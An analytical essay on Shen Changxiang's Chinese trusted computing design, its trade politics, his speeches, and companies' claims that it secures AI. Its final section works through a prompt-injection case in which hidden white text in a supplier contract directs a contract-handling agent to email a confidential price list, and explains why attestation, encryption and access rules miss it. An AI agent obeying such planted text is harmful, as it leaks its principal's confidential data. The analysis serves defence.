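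Foreign companies and governments see China's cybersecurity rules as a trade barrier. Their strongest evidence is the 2007 rules for the protection scheme. At grade three and above, operators had to choose security products from makers with Chinese investors or state control, and China had to own the intellectual property in the core technology. A foreign supplier could not meet those conditions by making a safer product. The Office of the United States Trade Representative warned that applying the scheme broadly could hurt American sales of security technology. In 2016 more than 40 international business groups told Premier Li Keqiang that the planned cybersecurity rules would weaken security and cut China off from the global digital economy. Companies also worried about trade secrets. Fortune reported that the cybersecurity bill would make foreign companies share their underlying software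 with government inspectors.

Ni's distinction is sound, and Western governments have used much the same reasoning against Chinese telecoms equipment. But it is a more direct argument for control over keys, updates and source code than for a test of who owns the supplier, because buyers of a Chinese product still have to trust its maker.

Purchasing policy has nevertheless moved in the direction Shen and Ni wanted. Fortune (2024) reported that guidelines released in December 2023 steered government departments away from foreign processors and Windows. The accompanying standard for operating systems requires one product line to support several processor families, including the Chinese LoongArch and SW64, which Windows does not run on.

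Trusted computing specialists have cooperated despite the trade dispute. In April 2017 the international Trusted Computing Group (2017) and China's national security standards committee hosted a summit in Beijing. The group's *TCG Industry Liaison Program* lists Beijing University of Technology, where Shen led his team, as a participant. Liaison members can join the group's technical working groups but cannot vote.

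## His public case for trusted computing and its extension to AI

At an online seminar on 26 March 2020, Shen said that antivirus software could not solve the problem of securing "new infrastructure", a Chinese building programme that ranged from 5G networks and data centres to charging points for electric cars. 360 Group, a company best known for free antivirus software, ran the seminar, and the Trusted Computing Industry Alliance and a CCF committee sponsored it.

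### The argument against the "old three"

*360新基建专场研讨会*, published by the news site Huanqiu (环球网), sets out his reasoning in some detail. Shen started from the premise that every IT system has logical gaps in its design and that attackers exploit them, which he called the permanent theme of cybersecurity. The "old three" defences (antivirus, firewalls and intrusion detection) deal with threats case by case, using experience of earlier ones. He argued that there are too many flaws to block this way, and that defenders should instead protect the logic a computer needs for its task from tampering, so that it computes correctly.

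That led him to trusted computing and the immunity analogy. For 5G, cloud computing, big data, industrial control and the internet of things, he said five things must stay trustworthy: the system's architecture, configuration, operations, data and security policy management.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. Shen's move from flaws to tampering is the problem, because protecting faulty logic from tampering also preserves its faults. His premise also applies to his own remedy, since people design the TPCM, the trusted software base and the management centre too.

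Shen could reasonably answer, though he did not in the reported talk, that exploiting a bug is often only the start of a break-in. The intruder then tries to install a tool, change a setting or keep access after a restart, and a list of approved programs can block some of those steps regardless of which bug was exploited. This makes trusted computing a useful second barrier, but does not justify giving up the first. The "old three" also differ from one another more than the label implies. For example, a firewall that admits only named connections works from an approved list, much as Shen's design does.

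Li Jingchun, chief expert at the state centre that reviews and certifies security products, spoke the same day and recommended combining built-in protection with shared threat intelligence. Yang Min of Fudan University, another speaker, warned that open-source and third-party code was bringing security risks into the new systems. This warning complicates Shen's case, because such code usually arrives inside software that the management centre has already approved.

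By September 2026 Huawei, a seller of Shen's design, was calling for defenders to find and fix flaws faster, alongside built-in security. Its global cybersecurity officer, Yang Xiaoning, told a national forum that attackers used to rely mainly on stolen identities and passwords, but now used AI to find flaws in bulk and write the code to exploit them. Science and Technology Daily reported that attack and defence had become a matter of hours, while the industry took about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw.

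The 43-day figure gives Shen's argument some support, because a machine that can run only approved programs has some protection during that time, which a machine waiting for a patch may lack. But the flaw remains until someone repairs it.

### The speeches of 2026

Shen made the same case in his two reported speeches that autumn. On 19 September he told a car industry forum in Tianjin that world-class intelligent transport must have a "secure and trusted" foundation. Securities Times reported little else of the speech. In a self-driving car, trusted computing could check the driving software's fingerprint to confirm that it was the version the manufacturer approved, but this would not show whether that version can recognise a pedestrian in the rain.

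On 5 November, at the trusted computing industry's annual forum in Beijing, he listed six results the design should achieve, according to 中华网. The table lists each result with the part of the design that would help achieve it and an attack or failure that could still defeat it.

| Shen's goal | What the design contributes | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot get in | Checks on connecting machines and a list of approved programs | A stolen password, or a bug in an approved program |
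| Unauthorised people cannot obtain important information | Access rules | An authorised user or program that misuses its access |
| Stolen secrets are unreadable | Encryption, with keys held in hardware | Theft after an approved program has decrypted the data |
| Nobody can alter the system or its information | Measurement against expected values | False data entered through an approved program |
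| The system does not stop working | Blocking malicious code before it does damage | A flood of network traffic, or a reboot forced by the protective side |
| Attackers cannot deny what they did | Signed reports and audit records | Records that lead to a stolen account instead of a person |

The list is more sober than the immunity slogan. Shen's third goal, making stolen secrets unreadable, would be unnecessary if his first, keeping attackers out, always succeeded. The list therefore allows for that goal to fail, as a good defence should. The fifth goal, keeping the system working, is the least convincing, because many ways of stopping a system leave its software intact.

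Little in the speech was new. In his 2016 paper, Shen promised to measure and control the whole process of computing, and in 2026 he again promised computing that would be "measurable and controllable" throughout. He called cryptography the system's "gene" in 2020 and its "gene antibody" in 2026. This consistency is partly a strength, since hashes and roots of trust do not go out of date just because attackers have new tools. But the published summary of the speech gives no account of attacks stopped or missed, which one might expect after a decade. Shen instead called for a chain from basic research to industrial use, joint work on technical bottlenecks, and large-scale adoption of trusted products.

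Shen's side also claims that China's work on trusted computing came first. According to 环球网, China began a project on a comprehensive trusted computing protection system in 1992, and the system passed its official evaluation in February 1995, three months before the Academy elected Shen. The seminar report does not name the developers or describe what the system could do, so only the dates suggest a link to his election.

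### Shen's own words on AI

The published accounts of these three talks contain no statement by Shen about AI. Its absence in 2020 is noticeable because Li Jingchun named AI as a field of new infrastructure. Intelligent transport and the November forum, where a company won awards for combining trusted computing with AI, would also have been natural occasions to discuss it. But the accounts are short and Shen speaks often, so he may well have discussed AI elsewhere. For now, it is safer not to credit him with the detailed AI claims that companies make for his design.

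Shen's five conditions from 2020 suggest what he would protect in an AI system. Model files and training data would count as data, settings as configuration, and the actions of an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with other software) as operations. A model's own goals do not clearly fit any of the five conditions. Shen's argument is about attackers who tamper with a system that would otherwise compute correctly. A model that learned the wrong goal in training could behave badly without any attacker, and its file would still match the approved fingerprint.

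Some of Shen's peers have publicly raised that danger. In September 2024 Zhang Yaqin, another member of the Academy, and the Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi met foreign scientists in Venice to discuss AI safety. In a joint statement, they warned that misusing AI systems or losing control of them could be catastrophic for all humanity, and that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024).

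### What the companies claim

Kexin Huatai has said much more. It started a "trusted + AI" strategy in 2025 and published a series of announcements as promotional items on 中华网 in the summer of 2026. The first, on 4 June, did mention loss of control. It concerned robots, self-driving cars and industrial agents. According to 中华网, the company proposed putting controls at the "interface" where AI acts on the physical world. This is a sensible place for them, because a limit on a robot arm's speed works whatever commands the model sends. The announcement was an outline meant to start discussion and did not include a product.

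A week later, the company released a white paper on defending against Claude Mythos, which it presented as built on Shen's design. Claude Mythos is an AI model from the American company Anthropic, though the announcement treats it as a method of attack. 中华网's *可信华泰发布《可信计算3.0防御Claude Mythos攻击白皮书》* (2026) says patching has "completely failed", a stronger claim than any in Shen's reported talks. It also says the company's "white cell" platform has proved itself in practical use, but gives no test results.

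The companies' favourite example is a Claude model that took four hours to attack the kernel of FreeBSD, a free operating system. This is an odd choice because a fingerprint check does not find flaws in an approved kernel. Run-time checks might catch changes the attacker made afterwards, but fixing the flaw would still require a patch.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Kexin Huatai's publicity listed the risks of poisoned models, leaked training data, altered firmware, agents that exceed their authority and attacks through unknown flaws. 中华网's *WAIC 2026盛大开幕* (2026) presents the company's "full-stack" product as the response. The case for trusted computing is clearest for altered firmware. It is less useful against poisoning, which can happen during training, before anyone records the model's fingerprint.

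The most detailed technical claims appeared in a promotional article of 17 June. According to the article, the TPCM can cut a machine's power or erase its storage even when an attacker controls the operating system. An off switch that the host's software cannot reach would be valuable for AI if something reliable decided when to use it. The article also matches the design to four aims that it attributes to an American government concept note on AI in critical infrastructure: security, reliability, explainability and privacy. Two of these matches are poor. For reliability, the article offers continuous measurement, which can show that a model is the approved one but not that it gives good answers. The audit logs offered for explainability record what a system did, but not why the model produced that result.

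Kexin Huatai has also led the drafting of an industry standard, a technical specification for "trusted computing AI appliances" numbered T/ZTCIA 009—2026, which 中华网 described as China's first. An AI appliance is a server sold with a model already installed, so that a bank or ministry can run it on its own premises. The specification belongs to the same voluntary series as the alliance's 2025 specification for TPCMs in server management chips (number 005). The announcement gives the new specification's title and number but none of its requirements, so it doesn't show whether an appliance must control what an agent does or only check the software underneath. Kexin Huatai also chairs the alliance and sells such products, so certification against the standard would be more credible if an independent laboratory did the testing.

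### One malicious instruction

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle contracts, and the agent may read suppliers' documents, look up the company's confidential price list and send email. A supplier submits a contract with a line in white text on a white background that tells the agent to email the price list to the supplier. A person would not see the line, but the model reads it and may follow it. Security engineers call this prompt injection. According to the article of 17 June, as reported by 中华网, a trusted computing policy engine can block it directly.

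Encrypting the model files would not prevent this attack. The design encrypts the files with a Chinese algorithm and keeps the key in the TPCM, so a thief who copied the disk could not use the model. But whoever wrote the contract is not trying to steal it. The machine has to decrypt the genuine model before the agent can run it, and the malicious line reaches the agent as ordinary text.

Run-time measurement would help if the contract instead exploited a bug in the program that opens it and altered the operating system's kernel. The protective software could find the change at its next check, although an email may be sent before then. In the white-text case it would find no change, because the kernel, the agent's program and the model all match their approved fingerprints. Fingerprinting the text given to the model would not help either, because every contract is different and there is no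 expected value to compare it with.

International methods have the same limit. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) describes how protected hardware can prove that models, data and computations are unaltered. Bursell heads an industry consortium that promotes this technology. In the contract case, the proof would be accurate, but the price list would still be sent to the supplier.

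Access rules have the best chance. The system in the June article checks who is performing each action, on what, by what operation and in what environment. Such rules could stop the agent opening payroll files, running new programs or writing to unknown addresses. If the supplier had asked for the list to be sent to a stranger, a rule limiting email to registered suppliers would have prevented the leak.

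This supplier is registered, though, and the agent is allowed to read the price list and write to suppliers. An employee might properly ask it to send a price from the list to the same address. The agent, file, operation and environment are the same in both cases. Only the source of the request differs, and the four-part rule does not record that.

A stricter rule could stop the agent from sending confidential files without a person's approval once it had opened an outsider's document. This resembles the military rule against copying secrets into unclassified files, so the secure operating system Shen worked on for the navy may be more relevant to this problem than measurement is. The rule would be inconvenient, because an agent that reads contracts all day would constantly need approval.

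Kexin Huatai conceded part of the difficulty when it launched a language model called Kxmind_TC on 3 July, about two weeks after the claim about blocking prompt injection. In its launch publicity, the company acknowledged that trusted computing products still offered static protection for individual machines and struggled with the changing behaviour of models and agents. It argued that security means allowing only expected behaviour, and that another model has to determine what is expected because fixed rules no longer can, according to 中华网's *Kxmind_TC可信计算技术大模型的发布带来AI系统安全新基因* (2026).

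A second model could act as a guard and flag an email with a price list attached as a strange response to a contract. But its judgement can be wrong, while a fingerprint comparison has a definite answer. If the guard model also reads the contract, the supplier can include a line of white text meant for it too.
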